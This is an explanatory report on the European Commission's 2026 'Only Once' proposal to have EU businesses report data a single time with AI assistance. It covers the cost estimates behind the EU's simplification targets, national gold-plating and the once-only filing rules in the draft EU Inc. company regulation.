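# Von der Leyen's "Only Once" proposal: using AI so that EU businesses report data a single time

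## Why EU companies report the same data more than once

On 12 October 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that the EU would introduce "Only Once". Under the proposal, companies would report data to public authorities once, and AI would help the authorities use it. Stanciuc (2026), relaying Politico's account of the speech in *Ursula Von der Leyen wants AI to cut how often EU businesses*, noted that von der Leyen gave no details on how the system would work, which companies it would cover or when it would start.

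### Who makes the rules and who collects the reports

The European Union makes law for 27 member states. The European Commission, its executive body, drafts and proposes the laws. In most fields, the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, must then agree on the text. On tax, however, the Council decides and only has to consult the Parliament.

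The EU laws that matter most for company reporting are regulations and directives. A regulation applies as written in every member state, while a directive sets a required result and leaves each state to write national rules that achieve it. Writing those rules is called transposition, and states often do it late or badly. According to the European Commission's *A simpler and faster Europe* (2025), about 1,500 infringement cases against member states were open at the start of 2025, and more than 900 concerned directives that a state had transposed incompletely or incorrectly.

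Transposition also lets states add their own requirements, a practice known as gold-plating. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the manual its staff use to assess the effects of laws, lists three ways states do this in reporting. They ask for a report more often, add data items to it, or extend the duty to more companies. Some EU laws expressly allow additions, such as a clause cited in the toolbox that lets states require further statements in a company's annual accounts.

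Companies usually report to a national or regional office, even when EU law requires the report. The EU has no tax offices or factory inspectors of its own, and its treaties leave member states to carry out most EU law. A factory that must report its emissions under an EU directive therefore reports to its national or regional environmental authority, which sends figures on to the EU where EU law requires it. Some reports do go directly to an EU body, such as the chemical registrations that companies submit to the European Chemicals Agency in Helsinki. Much of what companies report also has little to do with the EU, because income tax and social insurance remain largely national.

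Companies report the same data more than once because each authority works under its own statute, with its own form and deadline. Drafters of tax law specified what the tax office needs, and drafters of environmental law did the same for the environmental regulator, usually without a common list of what companies already send elsewhere.

### What the burden is and how the Commission estimates it

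A reporting obligation is a company's legal duty to send specified information to a public authority, either regularly, as with annual accounts, or after an event, such as an accident that harms the environment. It is one type of what the European Commission calls administrative obligations, which also include product labels, permit applications, certificates and records that a company only has to keep ready for an inspector.

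The toolbox separates the cost of these duties from the cost of changing how a company operates. In its example of an air quality law, keeping a register of emissions is an administrative cost, while fitting new filters to stay under the limit is an "adjustment cost". The toolbox then subtracts the cost of whatever the company would have done anyway, since most businesses would keep accounts even if the law didn't require it. The remainder is the administrative burden, which is the time and money a company spends on supplying information only because the law requires it.

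In March 2023 the Commission set a goal of cutting the reporting burden by 25%. It later added a 35% target for small and medium-sized enterprises, broadly those with fewer than 250 staff. In February 2025 it extended both targets to all recurring administrative costs. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had put those costs at €150 billion for 2022, so a 25% cut comes to €37.5 billion a year. The Commission wants to meet the targets by the end of its mandate in 2029, while the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* gives the deadline as 2030.

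In January 2025, von der Leyen told journalists that a 25% cut in the reporting burden alone would save businesses €37.5 billion, Hodgson reported in *Commission plans to set up anti-red tape brigade*. The February document gave the same figure for a quarter of all recurring administrative costs, and noted that reporting costs are only part of these.

To estimate what a particular law adds or removes, the Commission uses a method called the Standard Cost Model. The formula is simple:

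Administrative cost = Σ (P × Q) for new obligations − Σ (P × Q) for removed obligations

P, the price of doing the task once, is the hourly labour cost multiplied by the hours needed. Q is the number of companies multiplied by how often each must do the task in a year. The toolbox illustrates the inputs with 100,000 small and medium-sized firms that each fill in one annual form, which takes 25 hours of an engineer's time and 5 hours of a clerk's. At invented rates of €60 an hour for the engineer and €30 for the clerk, one form costs €1,650 and all 100,000 cost €165 million a year. If firms would have collected 60% of the information anyway, the burden falls to €66 million.

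Small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the total. If the engineer actually needs 20 hours, the €165 million estimate falls by €30 million without any change in the law. The toolbox also assumes that every company complies fully and is "normally efficient", and the Commission does not try to predict what member states will add. The toolbox describes the results as a way to convey orders of magnitude to policymakers, which is a fair description of what the method can deliver.

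The €150 billion baseline is even less reliable. The European Commission calls the calculation "pragmatic" in a footnote. It took estimates that a high-level expert group had made by 2012 and adjusted them by the trend between 2012 and 2022 in member states that had data. Matti Ylönen, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, suspects that the underlying calculations go back to the early 2000s. He says in the university's *Flawed impact metrics jeopardize EU deregulation plans, study finds* that the Standard Cost Model relied from the start on a limited number of interviews with industry, and that the Commission relaxed the interview and data requirements further in the 2010s.

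Metsola and Sass, in *Commission's billion-euro savings melt away in new legislation*, a piece for the Confederation of Finnish Industries, also trace a figure of €150 billion to the same expert group, which the former Bavarian premier Edmund Stoiber chaired, and date it to the beginning of the millennium. They say that an earlier Commission president, José Manuel Barroso, promised a 25% cut by 2012 and later counted €33.4 billion in annual savings. If the total was €150 billion both then and in 2022, either new laws and rising wages cancelled out the savings or the two figures measure different things. The published explanation is not detailed enough to tell which.

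The European Commission's reported progress towards the target appears to count savings from proposals that are not yet law. The Commission says on its simplification page that its initiatives produced more than €22 billion in net annual savings between January 2025 and July 2026. Of this, €14 billion comes from twelve omnibus packages, proposals that each amend several EU laws. The estimates for the individual packages add up to €14 billion only if they include packages still under negotiation, such as the tax package at €1.97 billion a year. The packages that had fully become law by November 2026 account for about €8 billion, based on the Commission's estimates when it proposed them.

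World Bank evaluators raised a different objection in 2015: the model measures a rule's costs but not its benefits. The Helsinki release also cites this criticism. The omission is a serious problem when a government abolishes a report, but less so when a company stops sending authorities data they already have, because nobody loses any information.

Nobody knows how much such second copies cost, because the baseline is a single total that also covers labels, permits and the first, necessary submission of every report. In *A way out for our drowning businesses*, written for European employers and the Czech Chamber of Commerce, Mallia and Zajíček call for an inventory of what EU law requires of companies. They put the number of specific duties in Czech law at 10,000 and their cost at nearly €3 billion. Nobody can count the duplicates without a similar list for the whole EU.

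### One firm, four headcounts

Even with a list, deciding what counts as a duplicate would take some work. For example, an invented manufacturer of metal parts has 60 people on its payroll on 31 December, 48 full-time and 12 half-time. Eight of them work in a sales office in another town. The other 52 work at the factory, alongside six temporary workers employed by an agency. Six months earlier, the payroll had 57 people on it.

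Four authorities ask this firm how many people work there. (The definitions here are made up for the example, and real ones vary from country to country.)

| Authority | What it asks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office | People on the payroll on 31 December | 60 |
| Social insurance fund | People on the payroll on 30 June | 57 |
| Statistics office | The 31 December payroll, converted into full-time posts | 54 |
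| Environmental regulator | Everyone working at the factory on 31 December, whoever employs them | 58 |

All four answers are correct, and each authority has a reason for its version of the question, even if the firm's bookkeeper sees the same question four times. The statistics office wants to measure how much labour goes into production. If it copied the tax office's 60, it would overstate that labour by 11% and make the firm look less productive than it is. The regulator wants to know how many people an accident at the factory could injure. The figure of 60 is close to 58 only by luck, because it includes eight people who are in another town and leaves out six who are next to the machines.

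The firm could instead send one detailed file listing each employee's start date, weekly hours and place of work. The authorities could calculate 60, 57 and 54 from that file. They could not calculate 58, because the six agency workers appear in the agency's records, which somebody would have to link to the factory. The detailed file would also give the regulator, which used to receive one number, access to data about named people. The data protection rule of purpose limitation would then apply, under which an authority may not freely use personal data for a purpose other than the one for which it collected them.

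Authorities can also agree on fewer definitions by drawing up a shared data dictionary, a list of data items with one definition each. The regulator might then accept a payroll count on a common date. This would reduce the firm's work but give the regulator a number less suited to its purpose. Software cannot determine whether that is a good trade, which depends on how the regulator uses the number.

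The tasks that the European Commission counts as part of an administrative obligation include learning what the rule requires, retrieving data, adjusting them, filling in the form and submitting it. In the example, sending a headcount takes a minute, but working out who was half-time, who was at which site and which date applies takes longer. A single website with the same four questions would not remove any of that work.

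Companies still report many true duplicates, such as their legal name, registered address and registration number. These are the same whichever authority asks, so requesting them again provides no new information.

### The once-only principle

Under the once-only principle, people and companies should not have to give public authorities the same information twice. The principle is much older than von der Leyen's similarly named proposal, and its two forms place different duties on the authorities.

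One form of the once-only rule bars an authority from asking for information that the administration already holds. Companies gain a right to refuse such requests, and the rule fits into a single article of a law. But the authority still needs the information. If it cannot get it from another ministry, it will either do without or find a reason to ask the company anyway.

The other form obliges authorities to pass data on among themselves. This requires much more: a legal basis for each exchange, a common identifier so that two offices know they mean the same company, compatible computer systems, and matching definitions. It also spreads mistakes. If the social insurance fund has recorded the wrong number of hours for someone, every authority that uses its file gets the same wrong number, and the company may end up checking entries it used to fill in. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy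 countries, warns in its work on regulatory simplification that digital tools meant to streamline procedures can shift burdens instead of reducing them.

A ban on repeat questions would free the metal-parts firm from giving its address again, but the statistics office could argue that it may still ask for the figure 54 because it has never received it. A duty to share data would help with that figure, provided that the tax office or the social insurance fund records working hours. In its summary of the principle, the European Commission promises only that companies need to provide "standard information" once. An address is standard information, but a headcount becomes standard only after the authorities have agreed on what to count.

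The once-only principle began as a political commitment by EU governments. In the 2009 Malmö declaration, ministers responsible for digital administration promised to look into how authorities could ask citizens and businesses less often for information they had already given. The European Council, where the heads of state or government meet, called in October 2013 for efforts to collect information from citizens only once, while respecting data protection. The Commission included the principle in its eGovernment Action Plan for 2016 to 2020, and in the 2017 Tallinn declaration ministers promised to introduce it for key public services, at least as an option. In 2018 the EU adopted a regulation that made it binding for certain cross-border administrative procedures.

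When the European Commission set its wider savings target in February 2025, it promised to "further embed" the principle and to use existing data more, for example by pre-filling forms. It said it would do this with national, regional and local authorities, which run most of the offices that send companies the forms.

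## What von der Leyen proposed in October 2026 and what followed

Von der Leyen presented "Only Once" at a closed-door meeting of the European People's Party, her centre-right political group, in Taormina, Sicily. The news outlet Politico, which had a copy of the speech, made her words public. According to Stanciuc, she argued that businesses waste time giving the same details to different authorities, and that neither they nor Europe can spare that time. She promised that "we will introduce 'Only Once', to report data only once" and added that "with the help of AI the administration will ensure efficient use".

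The promise has no legal force because the Commission decides as a body of 27 commissioners, one from each member state, and cannot pass such a law alone.

### Who would report, who would share and what AI would do

Von der Leyen did not specify who would "report data only once", but her complaint about wasted time shows that she meant businesses. It is less clear what she meant by "the administration", which could be the Commission and the EU's agencies or every public office in the EU, including local environmental inspectors. Companies send most of their reports to national and regional offices, so a system limited to EU bodies would remove few duplicates. Including national offices would require the cooperation of the 27 governments that run them and their computers.

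The quoted passage does not mention sharing. For companies to report only once, authorities must pass the data on or all draw on the same database, so the plan has to include some form of sharing. The subheading of Stanciuc's article adds that AI would help authorities share the data, but von der Leyen herself connected AI with using it. The difference matters because AI cannot supply the legal basis and common identifiers that sharing needs, and ordinary software can already copy a company's address from one register to another.

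"Efficient use" could cover several kinds of work. Software might convert data from one authority's definitions to another's. For the metal-parts firm, it could work out three of the four headcounts from a detailed payroll file. It might also read documents a company already sent and use them to fill in other authorities' forms. Or authorities might analyse the combined data, for example to choose which companies to inspect.

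Using AI to convert data and fill in forms would save companies work. Using it to choose inspection targets would mainly help the authorities, and companies might object if a measure announced as a way to reduce paperwork led to more inspections. Where the files contain personal data, choosing targets this way would also raise the question of purpose limitation, the rule that restricts using data collected for one purpose for another.

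### The choices still to make

Von der Leyen left open the system's design, coverage, starting date and legal form. Each of these choices would change what companies get.

The narrowest option would cover only companies that adopt EU Inc., a new company form that the Commission proposed in March 2026 with once-only filing but no mention of AI. Few existing firms would notice a difference. The widest option would include sole traders, whose business data are often also personal data. Small firms have the most to gain because they rarely have dedicated reporting staff, but they are also the least able to check what an authority's software has done with their figures.

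The type of AI affects how easily officials can find mistakes. A program that matches companies by registration number follows fixed rules, so an official can trace a wrong match. A language model can handle free text and badly labelled spreadsheets, which fixed rules cannot, but it can misread a figure with no sign of the error. Someone would have to decide who checks the result and who is liable when it is wrong.

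A regulation could oblige authorities across the EU to share data and stop asking businesses for the same data again. Member states would have to transpose a directive into national law and could add their own requirements, even though the directive was meant to reduce them. A recommendation would not be binding. Whichever form the Commission chose, the reporting obligations would remain in separate tax, environmental and statistical laws, and legislators would probably have to amend many of those laws. All 27 member governments would have to agree to any changes to EU tax law.

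The missing date is a problem because the Commission's mandate ends in 2029. The Parliament and the Council often need a year and a half or more to agree on a law, and authorities then need time to build the systems. If the Commission waited until 2028 to propose a law, companies would probably see no benefit before the mandate ends.

### An earlier speech on AI and paperwork

Before her October 2026 proposal, von der Leyen had said that AI could make "a significant contribution" to cutting red tape, in *Speech by President von der Leyen*, a video message to a conference in Italy on simplification and AI. Stanciuc's statement that she had never before openly proposed using AI to lighten companies' paperwork is therefore too broad. The speech's transcript is undated, but she probably spoke in late 2023, because she referred to the 25% target for reporting, which the Commission set in March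 2023, and to proposals presented "this autumn".

As an example, she said the Commission was using AI "to map the different reporting requirements of EU laws". She said this saved companies unnecessary work, but gave no results.

The "Only Once" proposal in Taormina was new in that AI would process data about companies, whereas in the Commission's mapping project it processes the text of laws. Mistakes in a map of the law may leave a duplicate undiscovered, while mistakes in a company's data could lead to a wrong tax bill or a needless inspection.

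Mapping would still be useful for "Only Once", because someone has to find the repeated questions before authorities can stop asking them. In April 2026 the Commission announced another tool of this kind in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), its plan for how it will write and enforce laws. The IT tool, which is in development, will help staff manage EU laws and find overlaps, gaps and unnecessary complexity. The Commission also wrote that AI could improve the quality of laws and reduce discrepancies between them.

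In the same plan, the Commission says that it will apply the once-only principle whenever it drafts a new reporting obligation, and that readers will easily see where the information comes from. It had therefore committed to the reporting half of "Only Once", at least for its own drafts, six months before Taormina.

However, the Parliament and the Council can add reporting obligations during negotiations, including requests for data another authority already holds that the Commission had left out of its draft. The Commission complains in the plan that neither institution assesses the impact of its amendments. The Parliament used to do so in some cases, while the Council never has. The Commission wants both to estimate the costs of substantial amendments, such as new reporting requirements.

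### The letter to EU leaders and the pact against gold-plating

On the day of the speech, von der Leyen also wrote to the leaders of the 27 member states, who were about to meet in Brussels. La Provincia Unica Tv's *Von der Leyen ai 27* (2026), a report from the Italian news agency ANSA, presents the letter as the launch of a "Pact against gold-plating". Stanciuc quotes her as writing that a rule agreed at European level "cannot become more complex when transposed or implemented ...". In her Taormina speech, she also urged governments to sign the pact.

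Under the pact, each government would list the rules it adds to EU law, explain why it added them and assess how they affect businesses. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, adds a "review and remove" mechanism for burdens caused by such additions, known as gold-plating. The mechanism would be part of the European Semester, the EU's framework for coordinating its members' economic and social policies. Ressese (2026), in *Von der Leyen lancia il Patto contro il gold-plating*, reported that governments were to sign the pact by the end of 2026.

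The idea had developed over several months. In February von der Leyen told the European Parliament that it was time for "a deep regulatory housecleaning, at all levels" (Griera, 2026, *Von der Leyen says EU countries, not just Brussels, to blame*). In March the heads of state or government collectively committed to avoiding gold-plating. In August, in a speech to French employers, von der Leyen again asked member states for a strong commitment. The pact itself appeared on 16 September among the initiatives in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a leaflet accompanying her annual address to the Parliament.

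National additions make it harder to agree on one form for "Only Once". Suppose an EU directive requires factories to report how many tonnes of scrap metal they produce each year. One country copies this into its law. Another asks for quarterly figures for steel and aluminium separately, so its factories report eight numbers a year instead of one.

Authorities can calculate the yearly total from the eight numbers, but they cannot work backwards from the total. A common form would therefore have to collect all eight from every factory, which adds work in the first country, or collect only the total and leave the second country to request the breakdown separately. AI could at best estimate the missing quarterly figures, which would be of little use to an environmental regulator when the factory knows the real ones.

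Even so, gold-plating and duplication are separate problems. None of the eight numbers is a duplicate, and a company could send each of them once and still do more work than the directive requires. The pact might get the second country to drop its extra questions, which "Only Once" by itself would not do. But the pact does not cover reports that have nothing to do with EU law, such as most income tax and social insurance filings, and these produce many of the duplicates that companies complain about.

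A government may also have good reasons for an addition. In the April plan, the Commission counts a wider scope, stricter rules and needlessly burdensome procedures as gold-plating, but notes that the EU treaties expressly allow stricter national measures in some policy areas, including environmental protection. If the second country has a problem with aluminium waste, it can defend its separate figure, which the pact would mainly require it to explain.

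*Gold-plating* (2026), published by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that the pact does not go far enough. The April plan contains some evidence for that view. Member states can already flag national measures that are stricter than EU law in a database they share with the Commission, but the Commission reports that they don't use this option in practice. A signed pact would put more political pressure on them. But the European Semester works mostly through recommendations, which a government that wants to keep a rule can usually ignore.

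The Commission's stronger option is to propose fewer directives and more regulations that settle a matter completely, leaving states little room to add rules. In its April plan, the Commission says it will prefer such regulations for the single market. They would make a common form much easier to design, but national authorities would lose the freedom to ask for information that only they need. The pact would preserve that freedom. Even if no government removed any rules, the pact could still help "Only Once", because a complete list of national additions would show where a common form will fail.

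### The follow-up to December 2026

The new initiatives that the European Commission announced in September for the coming year did not include "Only Once" or any other proposal about reporting data once. The Commission listed them in a letter of intent, also titled *State of the Union 2026*, to the president of the Parliament and the Irish prime minister, whose country then chaired the Council. Those under competitiveness and jobs include simplification packages for banks and transport and a proposal to speed up permits.

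This is only weak evidence that the idea came later, because the list also leaves out the pact against gold-plating, which the Commission announced on the same day. The Commission may have left out plans that were not yet ready to become legislative proposals.

Three days after the Taormina speech, the European Council (2026) adopted conclusions on competitiveness. *EU leaders push for faster reforms amid energy crisis and Ukraine war* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the leaders asked the Commission for more initiatives to avoid gold-plating and cut reporting. They also wanted progress in 2026 on EU-wide company law and on packages to simplify digital, environmental and car industry rules.

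The Commission could meet a request to cut reporting through "Only Once", but it could also do so by abolishing reports or exempting small firms. Von der Leyen had asked the leaders to act on gold-plating, and in the same week they asked the Commission for initiatives on it.

The November work programme shows that the pact was still unfinished. The Commission wrote that it would "work towards" the pact and described the review mechanism in the conditional. It also promised further simplification of transport, housing and digital rules, as well as a "broader digital transformation package". A data-sharing system for company reports could fit into that package, but the Commission says only that the package is meant to reflect the latest developments.

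On 3 December, ministers for the internal market and industry discussed "better regulation principles", public procurement and a planned law on industry. The Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026) summarises the meeting in one sentence, which mentions neither the pact nor "Only Once". Governments had four weeks left to sign the pact by the end of the year.

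### What the €22.3 billion figure covers

El Español's coverage of the letter, *Von der Leyen propone un gran pacto contra la sobreregulación* (2026), presents €22.3 billion a year in its headline as the amount the pact is meant to save. In the work programme, however, the Commission says that the twelve omnibus packages and other simplification measures it had already proposed "could save" that much in recurring administrative costs "once fully implemented".

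Von der Leyen used a different total in her August speech to French employers. Von der Leyen (2026), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference*, put the savings from the omnibus packages alone at around €17 billion a year. The Commission's totals during 2026 cover different sets of measures:

| Month | Measures counted | Annual savings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Ten omnibus packages and other simplification proposals | At least €15 billion | European Commission |
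| August | Twelve omnibus packages | About €17 billion | von der Leyen |
| November | Twelve omnibus packages and other simplification measures | €22.3 billion | European Commission |

The August figure is €3 billion higher than the €14 billion that the Commission's simplification page gives for the same twelve packages. The page's figure covers net savings in administrative costs, while von der Leyen spoke of "annual savings", which may include savings on other costs. She also said that the Parliament and the Council had agreed on six of the packages, worth €6 billion, so most of the savings still depended on negotiations.

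The €22.3 billion is about 60% of what the Commission wants to save each year by 2029. It includes no savings from "Only Once", because the Commission cannot estimate them before deciding which companies and reports the system covers. It also includes none from the pact, whose effect would depend on which national rules governments removed.

The Commission used urgent procedures for several simplification proposals, and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, issued recommendations on how the Commission supports such proposals with evidence. The Commission responded in April by promising to prepare an impact assessment even for urgent proposals with significant effects, where feasible. In exceptional cases, it would publish a shorter analysis of costs and benefits within three months of the proposal. If it keeps this promise, a law on "Only Once" should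 have its own estimate of costs and benefits.

### Reactions from businesses, governments and critics

Two days after the speech, Homola (2026) commented on "Only Once" in *Evropa chce zkrotit byrokracii pomocí AI*, an article for a Czech technology site. Homola wrote in the headline that Europe wants to tame bureaucracy with AI but so far mainly has a slogan. This was fair in October, when von der Leyen had given neither details nor a date.

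The other reactions concern the wider simplification agenda. SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized businesses, criticised the work programme on the day it came out because the Commission had withdrawn a proposal against late payment. Its president, Davide Galli, said in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *Commission Work Programme 2027* (2026) that the withdrawal went against the Commission's commitments to small firms. The statement does not mention "Only Once".

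SMEunited cited a survey in which 52% of companies reported problems with late payments in 2025 and 71% thought a 30-day payment limit would be fair. This suggests that small firms do not always want fewer rules. A business waiting three months for a customer's money may benefit more from a new payment rule than from having one less form to fill in.

The employers' group of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), a body that advises the EU institutions, was interested in AI before the Taormina speech. In *Employers' Group launches study on AI-powered tools to cut red tape*, the group favours using AI to automate the monitoring and reporting companies do to comply with the law, which it says improves accuracy. It also describes AI tools that find administrative burdens in draft laws.

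Unlike von der Leyen's proposal, the employers' approach would have companies use AI to produce reports more cheaply and keep sending them to each authority. This would need no data-sharing law, and companies could adopt it one at a time. If it worked well, duplicate reports would cost less, so "Only Once" would save less money. But each company would have to buy and check its own software, and authorities could become less careful about what they ask for if answering seemed to cost nothing.

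Three weeks before the speech, an Austrian-led alliance of 13 countries made its own demands, according to Euronews' *13 EU countries call for 'deep cleaning' of European laws* (2026). The alliance wants a systematic review of how new rules would affect businesses and an "implementation and consolidation year" for clearing up existing EU law. The Commission already had a plan for "regulatory deep cleaning" in twelve areas, from customs to housing, so the two sides agreed on much of the work.

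The 13 governments asked for changes to EU rules, while von der Leyen's pact concerns what governments add to them. The Commission also has its own reputation to protect, since it acknowledges in the April plan that businesses may blame the EU for burdens that come from national choices. Reporting once would require work from both the EU and national governments, because a company can be asked for the same data under two EU laws, two national laws or one of each.

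Environmental groups criticised earlier plans to cut green reporting, which covered greenhouse gas emissions, water use and effects on supply chains. They warned that such cuts could undermine the EU's climate policy and set a precedent for further deregulation, according to EHN's *Von der Leyen moves to cut EU green compliance rules*, a summary of another Politico report. The groups were not commenting on "Only Once".

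Their objection would apply if authorities agreed on simpler common definitions and dropped figures that did not fit, but not if companies sent every figure once and every authority still received it. In the first case, the metal-parts firm's regulator might settle for a standard payroll count and no longer learn how many agency staff work near the machines. The Commission would probably record this change as a saving for the company.

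## EU Inc.: a company form with one filing

On 18 March 2026, almost seven months before the Taormina speech, the Commission proposed EU Inc., a type of limited company that founders could set up in any member state under largely the same rules. The draft law, the European Commission's *28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (2026), includes once-only rules for these companies. Founders would enter their company's details on one EU website, and the national company register would then pass them to the tax office and other authorities.

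### Who could use it and what it would replace

Each EU country would have to add EU Inc. to its existing company forms, none of which would be abolished. Founders in the EU already face 27 legal systems with more than 60 company forms between them, according to *EC presents proposal for EU Inc. as starting point for 28th Regime* (2026). The nickname "28th regime" refers to an optional set of rules alongside the 27 national ones.

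One or more people or companies could found an EU Inc. An existing company could convert into one within its own country once it was two years old or had two sets of approved annual accounts, so the metal-parts manufacturer could probably switch. The European Commission had start-ups in mind, but it opened the form to everyone. Governments, business associations and lawyers had told it that "innovative company" would be hard to define and that firms would have to keep proving they qualified.

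For a company that chose the form, EU rules would replace most of the national rules on how to found, run, finance and close a company. The company would still have its registered office in one member state, which the founders could choose freely. That state's law would apply to whatever the regulation leaves out, including most tax, employment and accounting rules. The Commission chose a regulation over a directive partly to prevent member states from adding their own requirements, a practice known as gold-plating.

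### One founder's filing

Suppose Inês, a furniture designer in Porto, wants to register her firm in Portugal. She opens the portal, which the draft calls the EU central interface, and fills in an application form. The draft leaves the exact fields to a later Commission act, but the form must collect the data needed to register the company, issue its tax and VAT numbers, and record its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Inês would therefore enter at least the firm's name, address, line of business and directors.

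She uses a standard EU template for the articles of association, which set out the company's internal rules, and attaches them. She signs electronically and declares whether anything could disqualify her as a director. The portal compares the firm's name with existing company names and registered trade marks.

The portal then sends the file to the Portuguese business register through the Business Registers Interconnection System (BRIS), an existing network that links the national company registers. The portal keeps no permanent copy. The register shares the file with whichever body checks new companies in Portugal, which under the draft may be a court, a notary or an administrative office. Because Inês used the template, Portugal must complete the check and the registration within 48 hours and for no more than €100. If she had written her own articles, Portugal would have five working days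 and no price limit.

The company legally exists from the day of registration. It receives a national registration number and a European Unique Identifier (EUID), which allows registers and authorities across the EU to recognise it as the same company. The register must then "immediately" send the data on to other bodies in Portugal:

| Recipient | What the register sends | What the company gets back |
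|---|---|---|
| Authority that issues tax numbers | Company details, EUID and tax data from the form | Tax identification number |
| Authority that issues VAT numbers | Company details, EUID and VAT data from the form | VAT number |
| Beneficial ownership register | Company details, EUID and ownership data from the form | No further number |
| Social security authorities | Company details | No further number |

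If Inês moved the office a year later, she would tell the register, which would forward the new address to the same bodies.

The 48 hours cover only the check and the registration. The tax and VAT numbers must follow "without delay" but have no fixed deadline, so Inês might have a company within two days and still have to wait to send her first invoice with VAT. The VAT authority may also ask her for more information if it strictly needs it and cannot get it elsewhere. The form collects nothing specifically for social security, so she would presumably have to report her first employee separately.

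### The articles that require data only once

Five articles in the European Commission's draft stop authorities from asking for data again:

| Article | Situation | What authorities may not request again |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | A company sets up an EU Inc. as a subsidiary | Information about the parent company that is available in BRIS |
| 20 | A new EU Inc. registers | Data the register has sent to the tax, ownership and social security bodies |
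| 28 | Any administrative or court procedure during the company's life | Information that is public in BRIS and the business register |
| 39 | An EU Inc. opens a branch in another member state | Data in the application form, the branch's register or BRIS |
| 82 | A solvent EU Inc. closes down | Liquidation documents it has filed with the register |

Articles 20, 39 and 82 also require the register to pass the data on. Article 28 contains only the ban, so an authority that wants the information has to look it up. That should be easy enough, since the article covers only public information.

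Article 28 has two exceptions. Authorities may ask again, case by case, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or abuse. They may also require documents that EU or national law obliges a company to submit "to complete procedural requirements". The draft's introduction gives tax declarations and bids for public contracts as examples. If authorities read this exception broadly, it would cover most of the forms companies complain about, because the law requires those too.

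The draft also leaves unclear whether Article 28 covers purely domestic procedures. The Commission's explanatory memorandum describes a duty to consult the registers in cross-border procedures, but the article contains no such limit. A Portuguese office dealing with a Portuguese EU Inc. could argue that the rule was never meant for it, although the article's wording weighs against that argument.

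### What the company would still report

The once-only rules cover founding a company, changing its registered details, opening branches and subsidiaries, and closing down. They also help with one yearly report, the annual accounts, which an EU Inc. would file with the business register. Another authority that needed only the published accounts would have to look them up there.

Tax and VAT returns, payroll declarations, statistical surveys and emissions reports would remain separate. The register never receives the data in them, so it cannot share it. The draft also leaves employment law and industry-specific rules unchanged.

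The public data could include one headcount, the average number of employees over the financial year. BRIS would show it where national law already requires it in the accounts and software can extract it. If the metal-parts manufacturer became an EU Inc., this average would be a fifth definition of its workforce. None of the four authorities in the example uses it, so the bookkeeper would still have to give all four answers.

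EU Inc. therefore removes only the simplest duplicates, which arise rarely. A company is founded once and seldom moves, while many tax and payroll reports are due every month or quarter.

### Linked registers instead of AI

The data sharing relies on the linked registers and a form with fixed, labelled fields, which ordinary software can copy without interpreting anything. In an annex to the draft, the European Commission had to state whether each digital system would use AI, and it entered "N/A" for BRIS, the system that links the registers.

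Article 33, on translation, does mention AI. A company that had to present a certified translation in another country could use an "AI translation agent" approved by the member state. Stanciuc's remark that the EU Inc. plan does not mention AI is therefore correct for data sharing but not for the whole draft. A bad machine translation could mislead a court, but anyone could check it against the original, which would remain in the register.

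The difficult part is agreeing on the form's fields. They have to cover what tax offices in 27 countries need to issue a tax number, because only the VAT authority may ask for more afterwards. The Commission would have nine months after the law enters into force to set the list of fields, and the law would apply after twelve. If the Commission took all nine, national registers and tax offices would have three months to adapt their systems, unless drafts circulated earlier.

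A separate EU system for exchanging official documents across borders does not cover company formation, so EU Inc. needs its own rules.

### Savings, costs and how the Commission estimated them

The European Commission expects about 308,000 companies to use the form over ten years and to save between €328 million and €440 million in total, or roughly €1,070 to €1,430 per company. Spread evenly over the ten years, the total comes to €33 million to €44 million a year, about 0.1% of the €37.5 billion in annual savings that the Commission wants by 2029.

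Even this small figure includes savings from parts of the package other than once-only filing, such as simpler company closure and a common scheme for paying employees in stock options. The memorandum doesn't give a separate figure for once-only filing.

The Commission gathered evidence on costs through two online workshops with start-ups and investors, interviews, and a public consultation that drew 1,467 replies. Small and medium-sized firms sent 96% of the company replies, but firms that answer a consultation on red tape are likely to be those with the most trouble. The estimated savings also depend on a forecast of how many founders will choose a form that does not yet exist. With half as many companies, the savings would be roughly half as large. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, gave a positive opinion in February 2026.

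The Commission estimates that connecting national systems to the portal would cost member states a one-off total of €2.7 million. Some would each pay about €50,000 more to link the bodies that check new companies to the register. The core of the once-only rules is the automatic transfer of data from registers to tax and other authorities. In the memorandum, the Commission gives no amount for this but expects only "limited" one-off costs because national administrations are already digitalising. Costs may be limited in countries with modern registers, but this is optimistic for those where the tax office and the register have never exchanged data automatically.

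The EU budget would pay about €51 million between 2028 and 2034 to build the portal and turn it into a central register, plus roughly €9 million for staff.

The 48 hours and the €100 are legal limits, so the actual time and cost of a registration may differ. If a notary or register spends €150 checking a company, the founder pays no more than €100 and someone else covers the rest. The Commission acknowledges that registers and notaries would lose income, but expects extra economic activity and tax revenue to make up for at least part of it.

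### Objections from notaries, trade unions and governments

During the consultations, notaries and a few governments stressed the importance of checking new companies, and legal practitioners said that founders need legal advice. The European Commission kept the checks in Article 14, which requires an administrative, judicial or notarial check of every new EU Inc. and lets each country decide who carries it out. But the standard template would replace any national requirement for a notary to draw up or certify the articles, and buyers and sellers of shares would no longer need an intermediary.

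The notaries have a financial interest in this argument, but they have a point, because sharing data also spreads mistakes. If the 48-hour check missed a false address, that address would reach every authority on the register's list. The Commission defends the check with the same reasoning, saying other authorities need it to rely on the data.

Trade unions worried about workers' rights, especially the right in some countries to elect members of company boards. They wanted the EU to first revise the rules for the European Company, an older EU-wide form for large businesses. Under Article 12, a newly founded EU Inc. would follow the board rules of the country where it has its registered office. The European Parliament's summary, *28th regime corporate legal framework*, also states that the proposal does not affect social and employment legislation.

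This reply does not fully answer the unions. The draft forbids states from requiring a company's registered office and headquarters to be in the same place, so founders could register in a country that does not give workers board seats and run the business from one that does. Ordinary employment law would still protect the staff, but they might have no vote on the board. Existing EU safeguards on board participation would apply to companies that convert or merge across borders.

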